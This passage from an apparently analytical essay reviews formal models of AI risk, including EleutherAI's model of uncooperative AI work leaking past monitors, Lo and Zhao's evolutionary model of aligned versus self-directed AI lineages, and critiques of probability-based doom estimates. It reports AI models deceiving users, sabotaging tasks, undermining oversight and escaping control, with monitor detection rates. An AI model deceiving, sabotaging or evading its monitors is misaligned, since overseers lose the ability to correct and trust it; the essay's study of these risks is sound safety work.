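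$$u = (1-O)\,[\,k(1-u) + u\,] \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad u = \frac{(1-O)\,k}{O + (1-O)\,k}$$

If k is 0.1, u is about 19% when O is 0.3 and 9% when O is 0.5. A leak of 10% can lead to an uncooperative share of 19% because leaked work has successors. If nobody corrects anything, O is 0 and u is 1, however small the leak, because work keeps moving into the uncooperative pool and none leaves it.

### How 5% becomes 25%

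In the full model, the corrected share changes over time. People and cooperative AI add to the stock of monitoring tools and fixes, but AI systems become harder to monitor as they grow more complex, and uncooperative AI works against detection. The corrected share therefore falls as the uncooperative pool grows.

Under EleutherAI's central estimates, uncooperative work rises from 5% to about 25% of AI labour. EleutherAI calls a future high-risk if this share exceeds 10%, though it admits that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

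Adding the complications one at a time shows where the 25% comes from. With the central estimates of 6.2% for leakage and 28% for today's corrected share, the simple formula gives about 14%. Letting the corrected share respond to the size of the uncooperative pool raises this to about 19%. The full model also assumes that 70% of the work people catch is thrown away rather than fixed, which leaves less cooperative work in the total and raises the figure to 25%. In the full model, the corrected share falls from 28% to about 19%.

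The uncooperative share rises gradually. If AI labour doubles every five months, it matches human labour in about a year, and the uncooperative share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years after that. The share then takes more than another three years to pass 20%. Because no single moment decides the outcome, EleutherAI advises against planning for a "handoff" to AI as if it were one event.

Several changes would keep the uncooperative share below 10% in the long run:

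| Change to one central estimate | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Less leakage from cooperative AI | About half |
| Uncooperative work reproduces less effectively | About 30% less |
| More productive monitoring | About 3 times |
| Faster fixing of known problems | About 6 times |

Even extremely fast fixing leaves the uncooperative share at about 8%, because people can fix only what they have found. Changing how much human developers leak, or how much uncooperative work there is at the start, has no long-run effect because human labour shrinks to a tiny part of the total.

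A small change in the other direction is enough for the uncooperative pool to take over completely. David Johnston, who directed the work, reports in *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* that this happens if the pool reproduces just 3% to 4% more effectively than the central estimate. The full model is this sensitive because a slightly larger uncooperative pool lowers the corrected share, which makes the pool larger again. If we hold the corrected share at 28% in the simple version, a 4% advantage raises the uncooperative share only from about 14% to 15%.

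### What the estimates rest on

Some of the inputs come from real systems. OpenAI's monitors flagged deception in about 4.8% of ordinary use of o3 and 1.6% for the later GPT-5.2. Google DeepMind found Gemini models sabotaging 2% to 3% of simulated coding and research tasks. EleutherAI takes 2.5% as the observed rate, assumes the true rate is twice that, and so starts the uncooperative share at 5%. The evidence for doubling the rate is weak. Monitors in experiments caught between 30% and 90% of misbehaviour, and organisations detect about 43% of their own security breaches.

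The speed of fixing comes from five model cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models. Scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months in these cards. Nobody has measured leakage directly, so EleutherAI chose the value that would roughly account for today's level of misbehaviour.

There is almost no evidence about the relative reproduction rate. EleutherAI sets it to 1, partly because each side could copy any strategy that worked for the other. That is a reasonable starting point, but the argument is too imprecise to distinguish 1 from 1.04, and in this model those values lead to very different futures.

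A bigger simplification is that the model treats all of today's misbehaviour as if it reproduced itself. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* says that uncooperative behaviour today is almost all leakage and can't sustain itself without human help. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative pool would end up at about 1.5% instead of 25%. EleutherAI expects the self-reproducing fraction to rise as AI improves, but has no estimate of how far.

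The model's result also depends on the speed of AI progress unless fixing speeds up in proportion, because EleutherAI measured fixing in months and then converted it to a rate per doubling of AI labour. Suppose AI labour doubled every two and a half months instead of every five, while fixes took as long as they do now. The fixing rate per doubling would be half the central estimate, and with everything else unchanged, the uncooperative pool would take over.

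### One prediction and many limits

When EleutherAI drew seven uncertain parameters at random from wide ranges, 35% of the resulting futures were safe, meaning they stayed below the 10% line. Of the futures in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour matched human labour, 60% were safe, compared with 29% of those in which it was higher. But every safe future in the sample had an unsafe counterpart, and the observed misbehaviour in the two stayed within two percentage points indefinitely, so low observed misbehaviour can't establish that a future is safe.

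EleutherAI found support for one of the model's predictions, that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same older AI system. Anthropic's model cards show this pattern. It is a weak test, since anyone who expects auditing tools to improve would predict the same thing. The scores could also rise because newer audits raise more false alarms, as a reader of Johnston's post pointed out. A more distinctive prediction is that the trend in observed misbehaviour will bend upward as AI takes over more of the work of building AI, because reproduction will then add to leakage. It would be much better evidence if this happened and researchers could trace the extra misbehaviour from one generation to the next.

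EleutherAI lists many limits of the model. It keeps leakage and reproduction rates constant, although both could change as AI becomes more capable. It assumes that correction never falls on cooperative work by mistake, so it gives little information about the downsides of safety measures. It also leaves out policy changes made in response to bad news. The equations are least reliable when the uncooperative pool is large, because they omit open conflict between the pools and the limits of what the cooperative side could handle.

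The assumption that leakage is constant matters a lot when failures are sudden. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, describes one generation of AI that is imperfect but not hostile, followed by one that is almost entirely uncooperative. EleutherAI represents this change as a jump in leakage to 90%. Keeping the uncooperative share near 10% would then take a thirtyfold increase in both fixing and monitoring. A model that holds leakage at 6.2% does not show that such an increase might be needed.

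Johnston puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions, which seems right. The model is more useful for showing which measurements would matter most. For instance, developers could keep old models and their usage records, then audit them again with newer tools to find out how much the original audits missed.

### When helping people pays

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives selection a larger role. Lo and Zhao, who work on finance at MIT, adapt a model of how behaviour evolves under risks that affect a whole population at once.

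Their basic unit is the AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a model. Instances that share an inherited policy, such as the members of a model family, form a lineage. In each generation, an instance takes an aligned action with probability f and a self-directed action otherwise. The aligned action provides a service to people but uses a fraction c of the resources that could have produced more instances. The self-directed action uses all of those resources for reproduction.

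There is a probability p in each generation that a shock, such as a failure of shared software, hits every instance in the lineage. People then restore aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. They may also hand out rewards in normal generations, with the same accuracy. The average number of successors per instance is:

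| Action | In a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | sH + A | m(1 − c + sB) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s)H + A | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

H is what human restoration provides, A is what the AI can restore without people, m is the normal number of successors, and B is the reward as a fraction of m.

If people do better than chance at directing their help, aligned instances have more successors in a shock. They also do at least as well in a normal generation if

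$$(2s-1)\,B \ge c$$

When this holds, self-direction is never advantageous, so selection favours full alignment. For example, if the service uses 10% of an instance's resources and people reward the right instances 75% of the time, the reward must be at least 20% of the normal yield.

Selection can favour some alignment even when rewards don't cover its cost, because aligned instances work like insurance. Suppose there are no rewards, people direct their help perfectly, and the AI can't restore itself. Only the aligned fraction f of a lineage survives a shock, while in a normal generation alignment reduces growth by a factor of 1 − cf. Growth compounds, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. Leaving out constants, this is

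$$p \ln f + (1-p)\ln(1 - cf)$$

which is highest when f = p/c. If shocks have a 2% chance of occurring in each generation and alignment costs 10%, selection favours a lineage that takes the aligned action 20% of the time. A lineage that never did so would grow faster until the first shock, which would wipe it out. Selection favours full alignment without rewards only if shocks are at least as likely as alignment is costly.

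Less accurate help and more self-sufficient AI both weaken the case for insurance. Without rewards, the favoured share becomes

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{(1-s) + A/H}{2s-1}$$

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. In the example, the share falls from 20% to about 15% if people are right 95% of the time, and to zero if they are right less than about 86% of the time. Even with perfect accuracy, it reaches zero once the AI can restore about a fifth as much as people can.

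### Copies that act together

These results assume that the instances of a lineage act independently, so that some can be aligned while others are not. Lo and Zhao also consider the opposite extreme, where every instance of a lineage takes the same action in each generation. That assumption may be more realistic for copies that operate as parts of one large system.

Such a lineage can't spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. Without rewards or any ability of the AI to restore itself, full alignment wins if

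$$p \ln\frac{s}{1-s} \;\ge\; -(1-p)\ln(1-c)$$

With the numbers used above, people would have to be right at least 99.4% of the time. At 95%, independent instances would still be aligned 15% of the time, but coordinated ones would never be aligned. Coordination makes no difference if rewards outweigh the disadvantage of being aligned, because alignment is then beneficial in every generation. Rewards are therefore a safer basis for alignment than rescue after a failure, at least in this model.

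### Enough alignment for people to survive

A lineage that sometimes helps people can still do them more harm than good. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth and self-directed activity lowers it, and that the effect grows as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the effect can grow without limit, and a unit of self-directed activity does as much harm as a unit of aligned activity does good, more than half of AI activity must be aligned for people to survive in the long run. The 20% in the example would be too little.

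Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from illustrative ranges, assuming that there were no rewards and that AI depended entirely on people after a shock. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of the combinations. Adding rewards worth 20% of the normal yield raised this share to 36.4%. These percentages are not probabilities of survival, since nobody knows how likely each combination is, but they show that restoration alone works only under rather special conditions.

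Those conditions may also disappear. A lineage can put resources into restoring itself, and once this protects it more than putting the same resources into alignment, selection switches abruptly from favouring alignment to favouring self-restoration. A growing AI population can also spread a limited supply of human help too thinly. Judging AI behaviour also takes effort, and if everyone benefits equally from the resulting alignment, people who leave the judging to others do better, which is Olson's collective action problem again.

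Human control can replace these incentives for a while, but selection resumes when that control ends. If full alignment reduces a lineage's fitness by 5% per generation and brings no special help, the lineage's size relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 generations of AI.

The model is least convincing where it treats the willingness to judge AI as an inherited trait, which spreads or dies out over human generations of 25 to 30 years. Companies and governments can change their rules much faster. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out institutions and collective decisions, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts.

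### Convergence and competition in the two models

Instrumental convergence is a source of leakage in EleutherAI's model. EleutherAI argues that AI can learn to undermine oversight without being trained to, because doing so is often useful for some other purpose. It also expects AI with more ambitious goals to conflict with oversight more often. But the equations include only the resulting leakage rate, so they would be the same if all the leakage came from sloppy programming.

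Lo and Zhao build convergence into their definition of self-direction, since an instance that isn't helping people always uses its resources to reproduce. Lineages that survive and gather resources become more common, so Lo and Zhao don't need to assume that AI wants to do either. This gives a different explanation for behaviour on Bostrom's list, which doesn't depend on an agent working out what would serve its final goal.

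The models also differ on competition. EleutherAI's model adds all AI labour together, so it has no rival firms or states. It could represent a race only as low investment in monitoring, which it takes as given. Multipolar failure is central to Lo and Zhao's model. An aligned lineage may help create a larger and more capable human population, but its rivals can draw on the same population without contributing. Unless people help that lineage in particular, it puts in the effort and gains no advantage. This is close to the concern in "Gradual Disempowerment", although the competitors here are AI lineages rather than institutions.

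### Breeding or blind selection

Neither model gives an AI final goals. EleutherAI assumes that tendencies come from accidents in training and from the influence of earlier systems. Lo and Zhao start with a variety of policies and apply selection to them. Both models therefore depend on whether AI development is enough like evolution for harmful tendencies to spread.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* distinguishes breeding, where people decide which systems reproduce, from blind selection, where whatever copies itself best becomes more common. He thinks that only blind selection, over thousands of generations, tends to produce selfish drives, and that developers are breeding AI to be helpful and obedient. Having many developers with different tastes doesn't make the process blind, just as having many breeders didn't make it blind for dogs. Boudry's *What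 Does AI Want?* adds the researcher Eric Drexler's point that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures rather than on whole systems struggling to survive.

Boudry was responding to the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who object that animal breeders didn't select for the intelligence that could help an animal escape control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they note that both sides regard uncontrolled AI evolution as a serious threat. The two sides disagree about how close it is.

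This objection is weaker against EleutherAI's model, in which uncooperative behaviour can begin as a mistake by careful breeders. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Those agents had no history of blind selection. However, the model's high-risk result depends on such behaviour passing to successors, which this case doesn't show.

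In Lo and Zhao's model, breeding and blind selection are the two ends of a scale. People are successful breeders if they direct their help perfectly and reward good behaviour enough. If s, the accuracy of their help, is one half, they help aligned and self-directed instances equally, so selection is blind. In these terms, Boudry's optimism is a claim that s and B, the reward for good behaviour, are high and will stay high. Breeders can also fail by selecting for the wrong thing. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) finds that when selection rewards only test scores, harmful beliefs that score well can reach about 32% of the total, even if a deceptive cluster made up only a tenth of the original pool.

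Boudry also argues that AI that escaped human control would be unlikely to wipe us out, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Lo and Zhao's results support this for AI that can't recover from shocks without people. As the human population shrinks, so does its ability to restore the AI, and the AI population collapses before the human one reaches zero. AI that can restore itself doesn't have this limit. In one set of 1,000 simulations with self-restoring AI, all starting from the same point, only 52% reached the level of alignment needed for human survival within ten human generations. Whether a simulation reached that level depended on when the shocks happened.

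## What is lost when the ideas become numbers

Lo and Zhao chose every rule in their simulations, which allowed them to report that 52% reached a safe level of alignment. Anyone who turns an idea into a model has to make such choices, and some of those choices leave out part of the idea.

### Too simple to inform, too complex to solve

Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider a version in which virtually any goal that people specify for an AI leads to human extinction if the AI pursues it to the extreme. They don't specify how extreme the pursuit would have to be. They ask what a model would have to contain to test the usual argument for this claim, and they take no position on whether the claim is true.

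The argument is that any goal we specify will miss some of what we care about, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take the world apart for resources, and people would not survive that. We could restrict the agent, but a powerful enough one would get around the restrictions.

Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a dispute about a rocket. If Bob argues that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't test the argument, however well it represents the engine. A model of extinction likewise has to include whatever the argument relies on:

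| What the model needs | A model without it |
|---|---|
| Things people value, built from simpler parts | An agent with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| A world the agent can change or dismantle almost anywhere | An online conference venue full of fixed objects |
| Outcomes that represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| At least one way round restrictions, such as using other agents, making copies or tampering with the restrictions | A copy of Earth built in the game Minecraft |
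| A real attempt to resemble what it represents | Chess, as a model of a medieval war |

The example of a room with three exits and an off state fails several of these conditions. It contains no people, so nothing that happens in it could represent human extinction.

To prove anything about such a model, experts would also have to find a strategy for each goal and show that it is nearly optimal. Each condition in the table makes this harder. A world of only 100 cells that an agent can fill or empty has about 10³⁰ possible states. The real world meets every condition, but nobody can work out nearly optimal strategies for it. Experiments might require building ever more powerful AI, which we should not do if the extreme version of Goodhart's law is true. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current science might be unable to establish whether the danger is real. If so, the lack of a proof that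 AI is dangerous is only weak evidence that it is safe.

Kovarik and colleagues reply that researchers may be able to split the question into parts that simpler models can handle. For example, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems don't need a realistic model of humans to address whether an indifferent agent would take resources. But researchers would still have to combine the parts, and a result from a world without people may not hold in one where people fight back. The claim about complexity is also a conjecture. Kovarik and colleagues show that none of their conditions is redundant, but not that every model meeting all of them would be unsolvable.

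### The same inputs in a different structure

A model we can solve may still mislead us through its structure, which tends to get less attention than its input numbers. Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* deals with uncertainty about the numbers, while a companion essay deals with structure, starting from Carlsmith's six premises. Multiplying the premises' probabilities is like tossing six weighted coins and getting a catastrophe if they all land badly. The calculation leaves out when events happen, so it can't represent someone solving the alignment problem before the catastrophe.

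The essay replaces the coins with a race between out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment, and unrelated disasters such as nuclear war. Its data come from a 2022 survey of people who work on or follow AI risk. The simulation keeps the average probabilities from the survey fixed and draws the dates at random from people's answers, thousands of times. Adding the dates lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%.

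Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe would come in 2045, 2055 or 2065 and a solution to alignment in 2050, 2060 or 2070, with all nine combinations equally likely. The median date for the solution is five years after the median date for the catastrophe, but the solution comes first in three of the nine combinations. Removing that third reduces 9.8% to about 6.5%.

The lower figure isn't necessarily better. The total danger fell by less than these numbers suggest, because much of the lost probability went to other disasters. The race model also depends on alignment being a single event that ends the danger completely, which Carlsmith didn't have to assume.

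The structure of a risk calculation can greatly change its result. Soares has argued for reversing the usual structure, so that catastrophe is the default and several things must go right to prevent it. With six fair coins, the risk is 1.6% if all six must land badly to cause a catastrophe and 98.4% if all six must land well to prevent one. Averaging the two gives 50%, but that figure only reflects our uncertainty about which structure is right.

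A simple product of probabilities is still useful for some purposes. Carlsmith wanted to know whether the risk was large enough to take seriously, and the difference between 9.8% and 6.7% matters little for that. Someone deciding whether to delay AI needs dates, because in the race, inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 roughly halves the risk, and a product without dates can't show this.

### Fifteen developers who ignore each other

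Suppose that each developer has a 90% chance of keeping a safety agreement, independently of the others. Two developers both keep it 81% of the time, but fifteen all keep it only 21% of the time. This drop is unrelated to Olson's explanation of why large groups find it hard to cooperate. Coordination failure involves choices that depend on each other, but the calculation assumes that each developer behaves the same way whatever the others do. It therefore leaves out trust, the temptation to leave the work to others and the fear of falling behind.

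If each of fifteen developers keeps an agreement 90% of the time, we still can't work out how often they all keep it unless we know how their choices are related. If they all follow the same signal, such as a report from a trusted inspector, they might all keep the agreement 90% of the time and all break it the other 10%. If they lapse at different times, at least one might always be breaking it. The chance that all fifteen keep it can therefore be anything from 0% to 90%. For two developers, the range is only 80% to 90%.

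Dependence also changes how bad a failure can get. If each of the fifteen developers has a 10% chance of breaking the agreement for reasons of its own, and the rest give up on it once three have done so, there is an 18% chance that all fifteen break it. If their choices were independent, that chance would be one in a quadrillion.

The same problem arises in models that treat safeguards as layers, where a catastrophe happens only if every layer fails. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that relationships between the layers can make doom more likely than it first appears. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if one shared fault causes all their failures.

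Modellers can include dependence, but doing so can require estimating many more probabilities. Carlsmith included some by estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier premises were true. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, discuss Bayesian networks, which link each variable to the ones that influence it. Fifteen independent yes-or-no variables require 15 probabilities. If each variable depends on up to two others, the network can require nearly 60, and allowing every possible pattern of dependence requires 32,767. Jackson and colleagues warn that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates for such networks from experts.

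A game needs fewer numbers because the dependence follows from the payoffs. The stag hunt between two firms needed only four. So the objection is a good reason not to multiply probabilities of cooperation together, but it doesn't count against game theory.

### Agents that know the rules

In Peterlein's model, the brake takes resources from any company that holds more than 30% of the total, and the companies never react. A real company that knew the rule could split into three firms with 29% each and keep control of 87% of the resources. The formula for how strong the brake must be would still be correct, but the brake would never take effect. This is the ordinary version of Goodhart's law, because a company's share was a reasonable measure of concentration until the regulator made it a target.

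*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about evolutionary models. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare alternatives can't spread, but stability in one fixed game doesn't show that an arrangement would last if the game changed.

AI systems might also respond to what people have predicted. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns that misaligned AI may be more likely to cause harm in ways its overseers haven't imagined, because they will have prepared for the others. The paper suggests keeping some scenarios secret, which would make it harder for researchers to share and combine their work. People respond to predictions too. If a forecast of disaster persuades governments to act and they prevent it, the forecast may look wrong.

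Game theory deals with part of this, since in an equilibrium each player has already taken the others' choices into account, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' race. But players can choose only from the options the modeller has listed, and the modeller may not have thought of splitting a company. Fixed rules are more reasonable for agents that tend to react to a rival's last move, like the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. They are a much worse approximation for a superintelligence, because its skill at planning is the reason for the worry.

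### What an explicit model is good for

Verbal arguments have all of these problems too, but the problems are harder to see. Someone who says that competition will make developers careless has also assumed something about how developers affect each other and how they would react to a new rule. Anyone who builds a formal model has to write these assumptions down. Because Gallow and Tarsney did so, we can trace much of their disagreement about resources to their different assumptions about the route to an outcome.

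*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a policy dispute in California that a model helped to settle. The organisations involved used it to focus their discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options. Twenty of the 22 then agreed on the same plan, which the state legislature made law almost unanimously. Agreement about AI will probably be harder to reach, because so many of the relevant events have never happened. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) makes the more modest claim that tracing how hazards could lead to harm, and estimating how likely and how bad each path is, can reduce some of the uncertainty.

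A model can also show which measurements are worth making. In EleutherAI's model, for example, the reproduction rate of uncooperative work matters far more than its starting amount, which would be hard to guess from a verbal description of AI systems that build other AI systems.

Other people can also find mistakes much more easily in an explicit model than in a vague warning. Carlsmith published his steps, so someone else could add dates to them and see what changed. Thorstad could construct Dreamland because Turner and colleagues had stated exactly what they were counting.

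### Variables without values

Sienicki and Sienicki formalise as little as they can. They write the risk from competition as

$$\rho_{\text{comp}} = f_{\text{comp}}(C, X, D, W)$$

where C is capability, X is access to outside systems, D is competitive pressure and W is the weakness of safeguards. They have similar expressions for misaligned AI, human misuse and failures within organisations. They leave every function unspecified and assign no values, and they point out that putting such variables on a scale from 0 to 1 would not give them a shared empirical meaning. They also decline to multiply all the variables together, because a single zero would then make the whole risk zero. An AI system that stops running after one disastrous action has no persistence, for example, but the damage may last.

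Leaving the function unspecified avoids false precision, but the expression above is still a threat taxonomy written in mathematical notation. It doesn't even imply that more competition means more risk, so no observation could contradict it.

Their probability accounting is more useful. It separates existential outcomes that come with a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that don't:

$$P(\text{existential outcome}) = P(\text{catastrophe})\,(1-Q) + P(\text{existential outcome without catastrophe})$$

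Q is the probability that, given a catastrophe, humanity avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment. The equation is true by definition and doesn't assume independence. Its last term, which is easy to forget, includes gradual disempowerment.

The equation also shows why a measure of recovery can mislead on its own. Suppose ten of a hundred possible futures contain a catastrophe and humanity recovers in eight of them, so Q is 80%. A new safeguard then prevents six of the recoverable catastrophes and one of the two unrecoverable ones. Q falls to 67%, even though the number of futures with a permanent loss has dropped from two to one.

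Sienicki and Sienicki recommend measuring narrower quantities, such as the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, or that they can stop it after detecting it. Researchers could estimate these chances by testing real systems, although the results might not apply to more capable ones.

### Scenarios with estimates attached

Carpenter and colleagues want numbers, but they argue that nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has thought of. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that no one has imagined yet.

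Their model for dealing with this is terrorism insurance. A US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and some radioactive caesium exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta. No such attack has happened, but the scenario is specific enough for an insurer to work out the cost.

Under the proposal, one group would write equally detailed scenarios about AI, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how often each would happen and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine these estimates with data on real events, publish the result and repeat the process. Keeping the groups separate leaves the underwriters free to decide that a vivid story is extremely unlikely.

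Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst misses by relying on history. If an imagined kind of event happens λ times a year on average, costs ξ each time, and has a probability π of occurring to the analyst anyway, the expected shortfall is

$$(1-\pi)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

For example, suppose that known kinds of accident cost $1 billion a year, and that an imagined kind would happen once in 200 years and cost $1 trillion. The imagined kind adds $5 billion a year on average. If π is 0.2, the analyst expects losses of $2 billion a year on average when the right figure is $6 billion.

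This makes speculation look better than it may be. The formula takes the underwriters' estimates as the standard, and when Carpenter and colleagues add errors to the loss estimates, they assume the errors average out to zero. Nobody can check an estimate for an event that hasn't happened, and underwriters who share the same fears could all be wrong in the same direction. Carpenter and colleagues do consider over-anxious estimates, and they accept that scenario writers have blind spots and that one catastrophe can set off another. They think the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it, which seems reasonable because it would cost so little compared with the losses it is meant to estimate.

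### Three tests for any such model

Two important parameters in EleutherAI's model are the speed of fixing and the leakage rate. The speed of fixing is measured independently of the conclusion, since it comes from published model cards. EleutherAI chose the leakage rate to fit today's level of misbehaviour, so it has no independent measurement and the fit is not evidence for the model.

Estimates can also agree without being independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that language models gave an average probability of 10.2%, with the middle 90% of models answering between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human experts disagree far more. But the models learned from much of the same writing, very likely including published estimates such as Carlsmith's, so their agreement may mostly reflect what people had already written.

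Peterlein's brake takes resources in proportion to a company's excess over the threshold, and in the example with ten companies it needed a strength of about 0.25. If it took them in proportion to the square of the excess, the same calculation would give 1.25. The number depends on an arbitrary choice of functional form, so a regulator shouldn't rely on it. In both versions, though, doubling a company's advantage doubles the strength needed, and that result deserves more trust.

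Peterlein's single angle keeps very little of what we mean by an agent's values. One way to check whether a variable still captures a concept is to take the concept out of the situation and see whether anything in the model changes. Peterlein's equations fail this check for instrumental convergence, because the leading company would grow just as fast if it didn't want resources. The model of fifteen developers with independent 90% chances of keeping an agreement also fails, because each developer would still have a 90% chance of keeping it after learning that the other fourteen had broken it.
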